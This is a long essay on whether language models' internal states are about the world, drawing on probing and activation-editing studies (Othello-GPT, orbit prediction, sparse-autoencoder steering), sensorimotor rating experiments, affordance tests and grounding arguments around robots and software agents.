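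### Editing a board

Researchers can more easily test what a model uses when they know its subject completely. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) chose the board game Othello. A legal move traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. Li and colleagues trained a small network, Othello-GPT, on 20 million lists of random legal moves. Each move was one of 60 tokens, such as "A4", and they did not give the network the rules or any description of a board.

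After training, the network's top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01 per cent of the time. When Li and colleagues picked one of the four possible opening moves and removed every game that began with it from the training data, the error rate was still only 0.02 per cent, so memorisation doesn't explain the result.

They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong at least 20 per cent of the time, but slightly more complex ones had an error rate of 1.7 per cent. On an untrained network, the complex probes were wrong about 26 per cent of the time, which suggests that the low error rate depended on what the trained network had learned and not just on the probes' own computation.

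Li and colleagues gave the network part of a game and adjusted its activations until the probe's output showed a board with one square changed. They then compared the moves the network favoured with the legal moves on the altered board, counting as errors any illegal moves it included and any legal moves it missed. The network averaged 0.12 errors per case, compared with 2.68 without the intervention. Another 1,000 cases used altered boards that legal play could never produce, so the network can't have learned from its training games which moves usually follow them. In those cases, it averaged 0.06 errors, compared with 2.59 without the intervention.

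The linear probes failed because Li and colleagues had trained them to classify squares as black or white. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) trained linear probes on the same network to classify squares as "mine", "yours" or empty, where "mine" means belonging to the player about to move. These probes were up to 99.6 per cent accurate, compared with about 75 per cent for black and white. Because the players take turns, the direction in the activations for "mine" corresponds to black on one move and white on the next, so a linear probe for black can't use it.

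This made the intervention much simpler:

new activations = old activations + α × (direction for "mine")

Here α sets the size of the change. Adding such a direction to change a disc's owner led to 0.10 errors per case, and adding one to erase a disc led to 0.02.

Anyone who knows whose turn it is can translate "mine" into "black" or "white", so the two descriptions carry the same information, but they differ in how the network uses them. Whether a move is legal depends on which discs belong to the player making it, and a code in terms of "mine" and "yours" makes this directly available. The network predicts both players' moves, so a disc that is "mine" on one turn is "yours" on the next, and the word "mine" does not imply that the network takes one player's point of view.

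The network apparently uses its internal board together with other methods to predict legal moves. From about the middle of the game, Nanda and colleagues sometimes found the correct set of legal moves in an earlier layer than the complete board. Late in the game, most empty squares may be legal moves, so a shortcut could work. But changing the internal board still changed the predicted moves in these positions, with only 0.112 errors per case.

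Coelho Mollo and Millière see results like these as support for their view that prediction alone can sometimes select for states that track the world. The experiments show that the network has learned much more than which tokens tend to follow which. But Othello is a poor test of whether a model can refer to anything outside its data, because the random games weren't played on physical boards and a list of moves determines the position in a way that ordinary text doesn't determine the facts.

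### Predicting orbits without Newton's laws

Good predictions don't show that a network has the structure we would use to make them. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a network on the orbits of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. On new systems, its predictions of the planets' positions had an R² above 0.9999. They then fine-tuned it to give the gravitational force on a planet, which according to Newton's law is

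F ∝ m₁m₂ ÷ r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the two bodies and r is the distance between them. If the network had already been using something like this law, it should have needed only a few examples.

The network predicted forces poorly. Vafa and colleagues took its predictions for five samples of solar systems and ran a program that searches for a formula to fit a set of numbers. The program found a different formula for each sample, none of them close to Newton's law of gravitation. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't include distance. When they gave a comparison model the true masses, positions and velocities, the same method recovered the correct law every time.

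This is good evidence that the network didn't have Newton's law in a form it could easily apply to a new task. But the force on a planet is proportional to its mass, while its orbit hardly depends on its mass. So part of what the new task required had made little difference to the network's success in training.

Vafa and colleagues also tested networks trained on Othello. They gave each board an arbitrary label, 0 or 1, fine-tuned a network on a few labelled games, and checked whether it gave the same label to different games that lead to the same board. On a scale where 1 is perfect, an Othello-trained network with the same general design as Othello-GPT scored 0.70. One that started from random weights scored 0.71, so training on Othello hadn't improved the score.

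The networks tended to treat different boards alike if they allowed the same next moves. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned a network to output the whole board, it often got some squares wrong but still produced a board with exactly the right legal moves. They suggest it recovered only enough of the board to work out the legal next moves.

The earlier Othello experiments also judged success by legal moves, so they may not conflict with this. Li and colleagues changed the representation of each square in turn to see which squares mattered to a particular prediction. In the network trained on random games, the squares that mattered were almost always those that made the move legal. In another network, trained on championship games, many other squares mattered too, as we would expect if it was predicting the moves of players trying to win. A probe may be able to read the whole board from the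 activations even though the network relies on only part of it for any one prediction.

Vafa and colleagues' test changes the network by fine-tuning it, so it measures what the network readily learns to do next. Editing the activations shows what the network is using now. A network could use the board to predict moves and still make little use of it when learning arbitrary labels.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) later found in *From Kepler to Newton* that the orbit result depended heavily on how the network received its data. They point out that Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate's range into 7,000 intervals, each with its own token. Neighbouring positions could have unrelated tokens, so the network had to learn which positions were close together, and it learned this only roughly. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates instead, and added noise during training so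 that small errors wouldn't build up.

They also varied how much of an orbit the network could see. When it saw 100 past positions, a linear probe could recover the shape and orientation of the planet's elliptical orbit from its activations (R² of about 0.998), as in Kepler's geometric account. When it saw only two, a probe could recover the gravitational force (about 0.999). Two recent positions are enough to calculate the next one with Newton's law, but too few to fit a curve to the whole orbit. The network that saw more of the orbit predicted better over long stretches.

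Each probe also worked fairly well on the other network, with an R² of about 0.9. We could therefore find force in the network that probably fits ellipses and describe that network as representing force. Liu and colleagues used only probes, and they acknowledge that probing requires knowing in advance what to look for. Changing the force and the shape of the ellipse separately would better test which one each network uses.

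What a particular network does may fit neither Kepler's description nor Newton's. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that a model's contents may be partly or wholly alien, because the distinctions that help it predict or earn reward needn't match ours. The category "boards with the same legal moves" is a mild example, since few Othello players would use it to describe a position.

### When a correspondence grounds content

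Some philosophers think a model's internal map can connect it to the world. In a *structural correspondence*, relations among internal states mirror relations among things outside the model. For example, the activations for Paris might be closer to those for Brussels than to those for Tokyo, just as Paris is closer to Brussels than to Tokyo. Similar correspondences exist for colours. On this view, a text-only model might represent places without having had contact with them.

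Williams accepts that such correspondences can help ground content, but argues that they are far too cheap to do it alone. Distances among states in a frog's brain might happen to match distances among asteroids in a remote galaxy, and the frog's brain wouldn't represent the asteroids. He therefore requires the system to *exploit* the correspondence, and divides this requirement into two questions:

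- **Causal sensitivity.** Do the relations among internal states affect what the system does? Neurons might differ slightly in colour, and their colours might correspond to something outside, but nothing in the brain responds to those differences.
- **Success relevance.** Does the system succeed at its task because the relations among its internal states match those among the things outside?

The place cells in a rat's hippocampus are the standard example of a system that meets both conditions. Each cell is most active in a particular part of the rat's surroundings, and cells for neighbouring places tend to be strongly connected. According to several models of route-finding, the rat can find a short route to its goal without moving, by running activity through these cells. If the connections didn't match the layout of the rat's surroundings, the route would be wrong.

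Language models sometimes show causal sensitivity. Williams describes an experiment by Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) on how models answer questions about capital cities. At certain layers, adding a vector to the activations shifted the likely output from "Poland" to "Warsaw". Adding the same vector during other prompts could shift "China" towards "Beijing" and "Somalia" towards "Mogadishu". It had no effect in 37 per cent of cases, so it can't fully explain how the models answer such questions. But the experiment suggests that a relation between vectors, not just the individual vectors, can affect the answer.

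The second question is harder to answer for a text-only model, because its task is to produce text. Its success might depend on facts about countries or only on facts about how people write. The same issue arose over training and selection.

### Text that mirrors the world

A model's activations might correspond to the world only because they correspond to text that does. Writers tend to mention neighbouring cities together, so a model that tracked which names go together would also have a rough map. Gurnee and Tegmark cite earlier studies that had recovered approximate maps from word statistics alone. In one of them, Louwerse and Benesh (2012) report that *The Lord of the Rings* encodes the spatial structure of Middle-earth. Tolkien had drawn maps of Middle-earth, but the place doesn't exist, so text can have the structure of a place without being in contact with a real one.

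Williams replies that we can test the two explanations in cases where the word statistics and the world differ. For example, "Australia" may appear more often with "Sydney" than with "Canberra", and "Nigeria" more often with "Lagos" than with "Abuja". Researchers could adjust a model's activations to match countries more closely either with their real capitals or with the cities people mention most often with them. If matching the real capitals improved performance more, that would be evidence that the model exploits the correspondence with the world.

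He would judge a pre-trained model by how probable it makes the actual next words, and one fine-tuned for accuracy by how many of its answers are correct. A pre-trained model could still use real geography as an intermediate step. For example, to continue a text by someone who is bad at geography, it might start with the correct capital and then change it to a plausible wrong answer.

Williams discusses one experiment that comes close to his test. Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023) trained probes for latitude and longitude on two language models, then moved the activations for a city towards or away from its real coordinates. Moving them away made the models considerably worse at naming the city's country, while moving them closer helped slightly. The models therefore seem to use the states that the probes found.

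But neither model had been through reinforcement learning from human feedback, so Williams thinks the researchers should have measured success by the probability of the text rather than by the true answer. They also didn't try bringing the activations closer to the word statistics, so their result can't show which correspondence mattered more.

His test can rule out the idea that a model relies only on which names appear together. It's less effective against the more careful explanation that the model relies on how people complete particular sentences. Writers may mention Sydney more often than Canberra, but they usually complete "the capital of Australia is" with "Canberra". Because people's completions of that sentence for different countries almost always match the actual capitals, adjusting the activations to match one would also match the other, except where writers commonly make mistakes.

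In those exceptional cases, the result depends largely on the standard of success. Moving the activations closer to the real capitals should produce more true answers, while moving them closer to what people write should produce more probable ones. So the experiment could show that the model uses such a structure, but we would still need an argument about the model's training or purpose to say whether the structure is about cities or sentences.

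### What triggers a feature and what it does

The coconut pattern is a *feature*, a neuron or a direction in the space of activations that researchers can try to label. To find features, they often train a *sparse autoencoder*, an additional network that breaks down each list of activations x into a small selection from thousands of directions d₁, d₂ and so on:

x ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + …

Most of the amounts a₁, a₂, a₃ and so on are zero for any given token. Researchers usually label a feature by collecting the passages that activate it most and asking a language model what they have in common. The resulting label describes what activates the feature but not what effect the feature has.

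Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, compared this method with two that start from the output. One feeds a feature directly into the model's final step to find which words it favours. The other amplifies the feature during processing and records which words become more or less likely. One feature was triggered mostly by sentences about competition in business and finance, but amplifying it made words about war more likely. Based on both the triggers and the effects, the researchers suggest that the feature promotes "war" in phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

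The researchers tested the descriptions in two ways. For the input test, a language model used a description to write sentences that should activate the feature and sentences that shouldn't, and the researchers checked which activated it more. For the output test, they amplified the feature and two others in turn, and another language model chose which of the three resulting sets of texts fitted the description. Descriptions based on triggers generally did better on the input test, and descriptions based on effects did better on the output test, often by a wide margin (up to 15 to 30 per cent). Combining the two kinds usually worked best.

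Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, measured the difference for individual features in two sizes of Google's Gemma-2. For each feature, they listed the 20 words it should promote most at the model's final step. The feature's *input score* is the share of its strongest triggers that are on this list. Its *output score* is how much more likely the model became to continue with a word from the list when they amplified the feature after the neutral opening "In my experience,".

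Few features had both a high input score and a high output score. Features in the first half of the layers typically had high input scores and near-zero output scores, and those in roughly the last third had the reverse. Features in between tended to score low on both. For example, one feature in an early layer responded strongly to the word "primary" (input score 0.82) but had an output score near zero. Another, in a later layer, had an input score of zero and an output score of 0.81, and amplifying it made the model write about hair.

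This matters for *steering*, in which researchers amplify a feature to push a model's output towards a topic. About 60 per cent of the features that Arad and colleagues sampled had output scores below 0.01. Excluding features with low output scores made steering two to three times as effective. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that choosing the features whose activations correlate best with a behaviour isn't the best way to produce that behaviour.

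The output score measures only one kind of effect, after one opening phrase, so we shouldn't conclude that 60 per cent of features do nothing. When Arad and colleagues strongly amplified the "primary" feature, the model kept repeating "school". This wasn't useful for steering, but it makes sense if the feature's function is to register that the last word was "primary", since "school" often comes next. The coconut pattern could also have a low output score if it helped the model answer questions about palm trees without making it more likely to write "coconut".

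The "primary" feature also shows why an action-based account shouldn't treat a feature's effects as its content. The feature promotes "school", but it isn't about schools. Under success semantics, if it applies here at all, the feature's content depends on what has to be true for promoting "school" to succeed. Part of that condition is that the last word was "primary", which is also what triggers the feature. Similarly, the success of the frog's snapping depends on the food in front of it.

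An information-based account of meaning has more difficulty with the "hair" feature. The feature doesn't respond to the word "hair" but presumably to passages where hair is likely to come up, so a label based on its triggers might not mention hair. The feature helps to produce the next words, so although it arguably carries information about them, it looks more like an instruction to write about hair than a report that someone has hair. Early features may be closer to descriptions and late ones to directives, though a score based on individual words is only a rough guide to the difference.

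Researchers call a feature "dead" if they have found no text that activates it. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found inputs that activated some dead features by studying what the features did when amplified. A dead feature that changes the output when amplified is the reverse of the pattern that appeared with "coconut" but had no effect on the output. If amplifying a dead feature made the model write about coconuts, we might label it "coconut" without knowing whether any input activates it.

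## What models trained only on text know about sensing and moving

Most of the theories so far treat it as at least a handicap that a text-only model has never touched the things it describes. This matters less under *conceptual role semantics*, which holds that a concept's meaning lies mainly in its relations to other concepts. In *Meaning without reference in large language models*, Piantadosi and Hill (2022) use this view to answer Bender and Koller, whose imagined octopus knows how people use the word "coconut" but couldn't find one on a beach. Piantadosi and Hill object that Bender and Koller assume, without showing, that meaning depends on reference.

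Piantadosi and Hill's best example is the postage stamp. We can imagine stamps made of glass, stamps bigger than a house, and ants that use scents as stamps. Nobody learned the word from such things, so they conclude that its referents can't determine the concept. Stamps share a role: someone pays for a stamp and attaches it to a letter to get the letter delivered. When credit cards changed what paying involved, people knew immediately that they could buy stamps with them. Similarly, "force equals mass times acceleration" relates three quantities without quite defining any of them, and it makes sense to people who have no idea what mass ultimately is.

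A model that has learned that stamps go on letters so that the letters can be delivered has part of the concept of a stamp. Piantadosi and Hill think text can teach these relations because people's concepts produced the text, just as physicists can work out gravity from the movements of the moon. They don't claim that models have everything people mean by their words. They treat reference as one optional part of a concept's role, which matters for some words but not others.

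The stamp case shows that a concept can apply to things quite unlike the examples people learned it from, but not that relations alone are enough, because "letter" and "pay" need meanings too, and people have handled letters and money.

### The same relations in many worlds

If meaning consisted only of relations among internal states, those relations would have to settle what the states are about. Suppose a model has learned that coconuts grow on palms and sometimes fall on people. Pair every coconut in the world with a different bowling ball, assuming there are enough. Now interpret "coconut" as bowling balls, and "grows on" as the relation a bowling ball has to a palm when its partner coconut grows there. If we reinterpret everything else to match, every true sentence stays true and every inference is as good as before. In symbols, if f assigns a thing to each of the model's states and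 π swaps the things around, then for any relation R we can define a relation R′ such that

R(f(a), f(b)) holds exactly when R′(π(f(a)), π(f(b))) holds

The mathematician Max Newman raised a problem of this kind for Bertrand Russell in 1928. In the book that describes his apple-talking machine, Putnam later argued that someone could reinterpret "cat" to mean cherries without changing which sentences are true.

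"Grows on" does mean growing, and not some contrived relation between bowling balls and trees. But on a pure conceptual-role theory, "grows on" also gets its meaning from its relations, so it can't fix what "coconut" means. A defender could add that terms like "grows on" can only refer to natural relations, such as growing or looking alike. Far fewer interpretations would then fit, and for a model with enough connections there might be only one. But the theory would then depend on relations in the world as well as on those inside the model.

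It might also help to tie a few states directly to things. Someone with an unlabelled street map who has found the station and the river can usually work out the rest. Piantadosi and Hill cite research by Patel and Pavlick in which language models needed only a few grounded examples to line up their structure with the real one. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) argues that even theories on which meaning comes from inference need some interaction with the world. Piantadosi and Hill can accept that, since they allow reference to be part of a concept's role. But then the states tied directly to things would be what stops "coconut" from meaning bowling balls, and a text-only model has no such ties unless it inherits them from the people who wrote its text.

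### Colours without sight

Researchers can test separately how much of the world's structure reaches a model through text. Colour is convenient because we already have good measurements of how similar colours look to people. In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* (2021), Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues recorded the activations that each of 18 common colour words produced in three text-only models. In one version, they put the words into sentences with a fixed pattern, such as "the skirt is red". They compared the similarities among the activations with distances in CIELAB, a map of colours on which distance matches how different two colours look.

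They measured agreement with Kendall's τ:

τ = (agreements − disagreements) ÷ comparisons

Each comparison takes two pairs of colours and checks whether the pair that is more alike in the model is also more alike on the map. With the fixed sentences, the best layer of the language model BERT scored 0.24, which means the two matched about 62 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50. The correlations stopped being significant when Abdou and colleagues shuffled the colours, so text does carry some of the structure of colour vision. But much of that structure seems to be available from simple word statistics, since FastText, an older method that gives each word one fixed vector, scored 0.23. The language models did have a small advantage when the researchers trained a linear function from words to colours.

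Even a perfect score would leave a small version of the bowling-ball problem. If colours were evenly spaced around a wheel, a quarter turn would change red into yellow and yellow into green while preserving every similarity. Real colours are less regular: the most vivid yellow, for example, is much lighter than the most vivid blue, so the turned wheel wouldn't match if lightness were compared too. This somewhat supports the reply that a rich enough set of natural relations leaves few alternatives.

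### Rating flowers and lemons

Psychologists have asked thousands of people to rate how strongly they connect words with each sense and part of the body. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, put the same questions to four language models, using about 4,400 words. When the researchers asked how much the models experienced a word like "flower" by smelling, the models generated replies that they had no body, so the researchers asked how much human beings experienced it that way.

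People don't agree perfectly with one another, so Xu and colleagues used the agreement between two people as their standard. The table gives the number of features on which they found no evidence that a model agreed with a person less than another person would. The non-sensorimotor features include how pleasant, exciting or concrete a word is.

| Model | Trained on | Non-sensorimotor (of 7) | Sensory (of 6) | Motor (of 5) |
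|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | text | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| PaLM | text | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4 | text and images | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| Gemini | text and images | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The text-only models met the human standard in six of the 14 comparisons unrelated to sensing or moving, and in none of the 22 related to them. The standard wasn't especially hard to meet, because ratings close to the average tend to match one person's ratings better than another person's ratings do.

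Xu and colleagues also used the ratings to compare how similar words were to one another. "Pasta", for instance, should be closer to "noodles" than to "roses". Both model families matched people less well on motor features than on non-sensorimotor ones, but only Google's models had a large gap on sensory features. For the two GPT models, the correlation with people was about 0.02 lower for sensory features than for non-sensorimotor ones, and 0.21 lower for motor features. For Google's two models, it was about 0.23 and 0.22 lower. Xu and colleagues suggest that people may write less about how they move, or that knowledge of movement may depend more on moving. Only the second explanation supports an embodied theory, and the ratings can't show which is right.

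Training on images appeared to help. The more closely people's ratings tied a feature to vision, the more GPT-4 tended to improve on GPT-3.5, and this tie accounted for 70 per cent of the variation in the improvement. For Gemini's improvement on PaLM, the figure was 26 per cent. But GPT-4 differs from GPT-3.5 in many ways besides images, and OpenAI has published little about the training of either. Xu and colleagues add that DeepSeek-V3 performed about as well as GPT-4, which they take as support for their main conclusion. Because DeepSeek-V3 is a text-only model, this result also suggests that images may not explain GPT-4's improvement. Conde, González and colleagues (2025), in *Psycholinguistic Word Features*, likewise found that models trained on images were no better than others at rating how visual a word is.

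Most of the models in these studies are now old. *The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) tested 21 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, on 751 nouns and 14 features, some sensory and some not. The best model's ratings correlated with people's at about 0.76 on average, compared with an estimated human ceiling of 0.89, and larger models did better.

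### Training on the ratings themselves

Hollander (2025) reported in *Evaluating sensorimotor knowledge in large language models* that models did poorly on the same kind of sensorimotor ratings, and proposed fine-tuning them on sensorimotor data. Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) tried this with GPT-4o-mini in *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?* Fine-tuning on people's ratings raised the correlation between the model's arrangement of English words and people's from 0.192 to 0.724.

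The improvement extended beyond the kinds of ratings the model had trained on. A version trained on Dutch ratings of the senses, with none for movement, improved from 0.105 to 0.345 on movement in English. Fine-tuning in a question-and-answer format helped much less, which suggests that the model partly learned how to give ratings. GPT-4o-mini isn't a text-only model, but the fine-tuning mainly gave it people's ratings, with no new pictures and no chance to touch or move anything.

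### What comes to mind

A model might contain information about how people experience things but make little use of it unless someone asks for it. Chlapanis and colleagues gave 21 models 293 abstract nouns and asked for four properties or situations that came to mind for each noun. They sorted the answers into sensing and moving, feelings and inner states, social matters, and mere word associations, then compared the proportions for each noun with those in people's answers.

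No model had an average correlation above 0.37 with people, although the estimated ceiling was about 0.97. In a second experiment with different words and categories, the best correlation was 0.33 and the ceiling was 0.91. The models produced too many word associations and too few feelings. They mentioned sensing and moving about as often as people did, but for different words. Larger models were no more reliable here than smaller ones, and the models resembled one another much more than they resembled people.

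This looks like the difference between information a probe can find and information a network uses. Chlapanis and colleagues found features inside Google's Gemma models that tracked sensorimotor and social content, and amplifying them made a model list more properties of the corresponding kind. So the states can affect the lists, but ordinarily not in the way we would expect from people's associations. This might be partly because developers fine-tune chatbots to give impersonal, dictionary-like answers, which would also make the models resemble one another.

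### Drying your feet with a shirt

An *affordance* is an action that an object makes possible for a particular agent. Sitting is an affordance of a chair for a person but not for an elephant. Psychologists have used unusual affordances to test what people know beyond word associations. In one story, Erik needs to dry off after wading barefoot, and he uses his towel, his shirt or his glasses, depending on the version. By an older statistical measure, "shirt" and "glasses" are equally unrelated to the story, but of the two, only the shirt would dry him.

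Jones, Chang and colleagues (2022) tested three text-only models on 18 such stories in *Distributional Semantics Still Can't Account for Affordances*. They measured the *surprisal* of the word for the object, which is higher when the model assigns the word a lower probability.

BERT and a related model, RoBERTa, didn't distinguish between the shirt and the glasses. GPT-3's surprisal was higher for the glasses, but it explained only 13 per cent of the variation in people's ratings of how sensible the stories were, while whether the object would work explained 34 per cent. The Conversation's *It takes a body to understand the world* concluded that models without bodies can't determine "on their own" which objects are foldable. That may be right, but a model trained on what people with hands have written about folding isn't working on its own.

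GPT-3 now seems very limited, and newer tests are harder. *CreativityBench* (2026) tests whether models can solve problems with objects that aren't the usual tools. The ten models it tested often chose a plausible object but then failed to identify the right part, what that part could do, or the physical reason it would work. Increasing model size soon stopped improving results, and prompting the models to reason step by step helped only a little.

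Models can also fail such tests for a reason unrelated to their knowledge of actions. Sattigeri (2026), in *Part Grounding, Not Action Knowledge*, showed eight vision-language models pictures of 19 objects and asked what motion a robot should apply. The right answer for eight of the objects was "push", and the models gave it once in 64 attempts. For a camera, they explained how to pick it up, which is a reasonable answer to such an open question. When Sattigeri named the part to act on, such as the camera's button, every model chose "push" for at least seven of the eight objects.

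Nineteen objects are too few to show much about any one model, and the word "button" nearly gives the answer away. But that makes the result more interesting for grounding. A model could easily learn from text that people push buttons, and all eight models had this knowledge. They were bad at connecting it to the right part of the picture, which is the kind of connection between word and thing that conceptual role semantics treats as optional.

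### People who have never seen red

Xie and Alanwar's review *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) reports that people born blind learn a good deal from language about how animals look, but learn colour least well. Judy Kim, Giulia Elli and Marina Bedny found this in 2019 by asking blind and sighted adults to sort and order animals by appearance. Sighted people find colour easier to describe than shape or texture, so blind people should have known colour best if they mainly remembered descriptions. The researchers suggest that blind people work out much of an animal's appearance from what kind of animal it is and where it lives.

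Kim, Bedny and colleagues later found that blind adults were less likely than sighted ones to say bananas are yellow. But both groups judged that two bananas are more likely to share a colour than two cars, and gave similar reasons. This fits conceptual role semantics quite well, because the blind participants understood how an object's colour relates to how it grows or is made and how it is used, even when they didn't know a particular object's colour.

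Few people would deny that a blind person can use "yellow" to refer to a colour. A speaker can therefore refer to a colour without having seen it or being sure which things have it. But blind people can hear, touch and move, so their case can't show that a speaker could refer to things without any senses. Nor can the case of people who talk about uranium without having seen it, since they have senses too.

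Psychologists have also tested whether people use their ability to move when they understand a sentence. In 2002, Arthur Glenberg and Michael Kaschak asked people to press a button to show whether a sentence made sense. To reach the button, they had to move a hand towards or away from the body. People were faster when the movement matched the sentence, such as moving away from the body for "Close the drawer". This *action-sentence compatibility effect* became a standard piece of evidence for embodied theories of language.

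In 2022, Richard Morey and colleagues, including Glenberg and Kaschak, published a much larger test. Eighteen laboratories ran one version of the experiment, following a preregistered plan. None found a reliable effect, and the average effect across laboratories was essentially zero.

This removes a well-known argument that understanding a sentence partly re-runs the action it describes, as Barsalou's theory would suggest. But Xu and colleagues also cite findings that damage to the motor cortex impairs people's processing of action words, and this evidence is closer to an intervention than differences in reaction times are. Harnad's claim is also unaffected, because it concerns how people first learn words. Someone could need her hands to learn "close" without preparing to push every time she reads it.

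### What a gap in knowledge implies

People gave "lemon" an average of 4.45 out of 5 for how strongly they experience it by taste. Conde and colleagues found that Gemma-2-9B, a fairly small model, gave it 0.01. This answer is badly wrong, but the error doesn't show whether the model has a state about lemons. It could have one despite the error, since Luke was badly wrong about Peano and still referred to him. It could also lack one, since the answer is wrong because of what "lemon" means in the question, whatever the model's states are about.

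The gap matters most for conceptual role semantics, which requires the least contact with the world. If a concept's meaning is its relations to other concepts, a model that doesn't connect lemons with taste is missing part of the meaning of "lemon". Piantadosi and Hill accept this, and expect models' concepts to get richer as the missing relations are added. But people's concepts differ as well. Xie and Alanwar cite a study that found between five and 13 measurably different meanings among 100 people for common nouns such as "penguin". If two of those people disagree about penguins, we want to say they disagree about the same birds, which is hard to do without appealing to reference.

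Closing the gap between models' ratings and people's wouldn't settle much either. An enactivist can grant that a fine-tuned model matches people's ratings perfectly and still object that no taste is good or bad for the model. Harnad would want to know whether it could tell a lemon from a lime. On a selection-based account, Wu and colleagues' fine-tuning raises the same doubt as training on raters' approval. It rewarded agreement with people's ratings, so the states it selected may be about how people say they experience lemons.

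## Whether tools and robot bodies change what a state means

Training a language model on people's ratings of lemons doesn't give it any more contact with lemons, but attaching it to a robot arm might. Connecting it to a computer might also give it more contact with what it writes about, at least if it writes about the files it edits. But a model can be attached to a machine and still receive very little input from it, as a comparison of three arrangements shows.

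| Arrangement | What enters the model | What leaves it | What feedback returns | What the feedback changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A language model choosing steps for a robot (SayCan, 2022) | The instruction and the steps chosen so far, as text | A probability for each possible next step | None about whether the last step worked | Nothing in the language model |
| A software agent fixing a program | The request, files and results of commands, as text | Edits and commands | Test results and error messages | The context, and the weights only if developers later train on the results |
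| A vision-language-action model | Camera images, an instruction and sometimes the robot's bodily state | Movements | New images as the robot moves | The current input; the weights change only in training, usually to match recorded movements |

A model's *context* is the input it is currently working from. Feedback in the context can affect what the model does next, but unlike a change to the weights, the effect doesn't last after the context ends.

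### A language model attached to a robot

*Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (Ahn, Brohan and colleagues, 2022) describes SayCan, a system that connects Google's language model PaLM to a one-armed mobile robot in an office kitchen. The robot has a set of short skills, such as "find a sponge" and "pick up the apple". Each skill has a *value function*, a separate network that estimates from the camera image how likely the skill is to succeed if the robot tries it now.

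When someone reports a spilled drink, PaLM gives each skill's description a probability as the next line of a plan. The system then calculates

score = P(description | instruction and earlier steps) × P(skill succeeds | current camera image)

The robot carries out the skill with the highest score, and the system adds that skill's description to the plan. This repeats until the best next line is "done". For the spill, the robot found a sponge, picked it up and brought it to the person.

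In SayCan, PaLM never received the camera image. If the robot had dropped the sponge, the plan would still have listed "pick up the sponge" among the steps already taken. Ahn and colleagues acknowledge that feedback came only through the value functions when the system chose each step, so it could miss a failure. Huang and colleagues later extended SayCan by returning scene descriptions and reports of success as text. This changes the language model's context but not its weights.

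In a mock-up of the kitchen, SayCan produced a correct plan for 84 per cent of 101 instructions, compared with 67 per cent when Ahn and colleagues left out the value functions. Eleven of the instructions tested whether the system took account of the current situation, such as how much of a task the robot had already done. SayCan planned seven of these correctly, but only two without the value functions. This is what we should expect if the value functions were PaLM's only source of information about what was in front of the robot.

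Ahn and colleagues say that the value functions ground the language model. Coelho Mollo and Millière deny this in the 2023 version of their paper. They argue that nobody trained PaLM on whether the robot's actions succeeded, so those successes can't have given its states any function. They also consider whether the worked examples in PaLM's prompt might set a standard of their own. But the examples teach PaLM to produce goals, such as "pick up the apple", which Millikan would call a directive and which isn't false when there is no apple. Coelho Mollo and Millière leave open whether a standard for goals could give PaLM's states content, but they point out that the robot's body would contribute nothing to that standard.

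The value functions are a better candidate for content about the kitchen. Ahn and colleagues trained them by reinforcement learning, giving a reward only when a skill succeeded. A high value for "pick up the apple" indicates that this interaction is possible here, which is close to Bickhard's view of representation. If the robot then fails to grasp the apple, the estimated probability was misleading, though a single failure doesn't make it false.

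### Neither necessary nor sufficient

Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that having a body is neither necessary nor sufficient for reference. In their 2026 post, they write that a language model "bolted onto a robotic body" gains no new power to refer just because another part of the system moves around.

A thought experiment from the 2023 version supports the claim that rich sensory and motor links aren't sufficient. In it, implants record everything that millions of people perceive and every movement they make, and developers train a network to predict the next few seconds of each recording. The network would connect the word "football" with the look of a pitch and the movement of kicking. But it would learn from other people seeing and kicking footballs, and it would be trained to predict recordings, just as a language model is trained to predict text. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept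 that the recordings would contain far more information about the world than text does, but they regard this as a difference of degree.

Coelho Mollo and Millière contrast this with an agent that Hill and colleagues trained in a three-dimensional virtual world in 2020. The agent explored, looked at unfamiliar objects and was told their names, as in "This is a dax". The researchers then moved everything, told the agent to pick up a dax and rewarded it if it did. Here the standard depends on which object the agent picks up, and Coelho Mollo and Millière have little doubt that the agent's states refer to the virtual objects.

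The claim that a body isn't *necessary* is less well supported. The main example is a text-only model fine-tuned for accuracy, and critics dispute whether such training selects for accuracy or for agreement with raters. The dax agent can't settle this, because it has a body of sorts in its virtual world. A better test would be a system that has no body but gets feedback from something other than people's opinions.

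### Feedback without a body

Software agents come close to this. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a language model plus a *harness*, the ordinary program that builds the model's prompts, runs its tools and returns the results. Suppose a user asks an agent to fix a program that calculates interest. The model outputs an edit and a command to run the tests. The harness carries out both and adds the results to the model's context. If a test fails, the model can try a different edit.

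This loop has some of what critics say chatbots lack. Bickhard requires a system to be able to detect its own errors, and an agent that predicted a test would pass can read that it failed. Cojocariu wants states that change when the thing they are about changes, and the agent's input changes when the program does. The agent also reads the file itself rather than a description of it. But if the file is a recipe for coconut curry, the agent can't learn from editing it whether the coconut will open.

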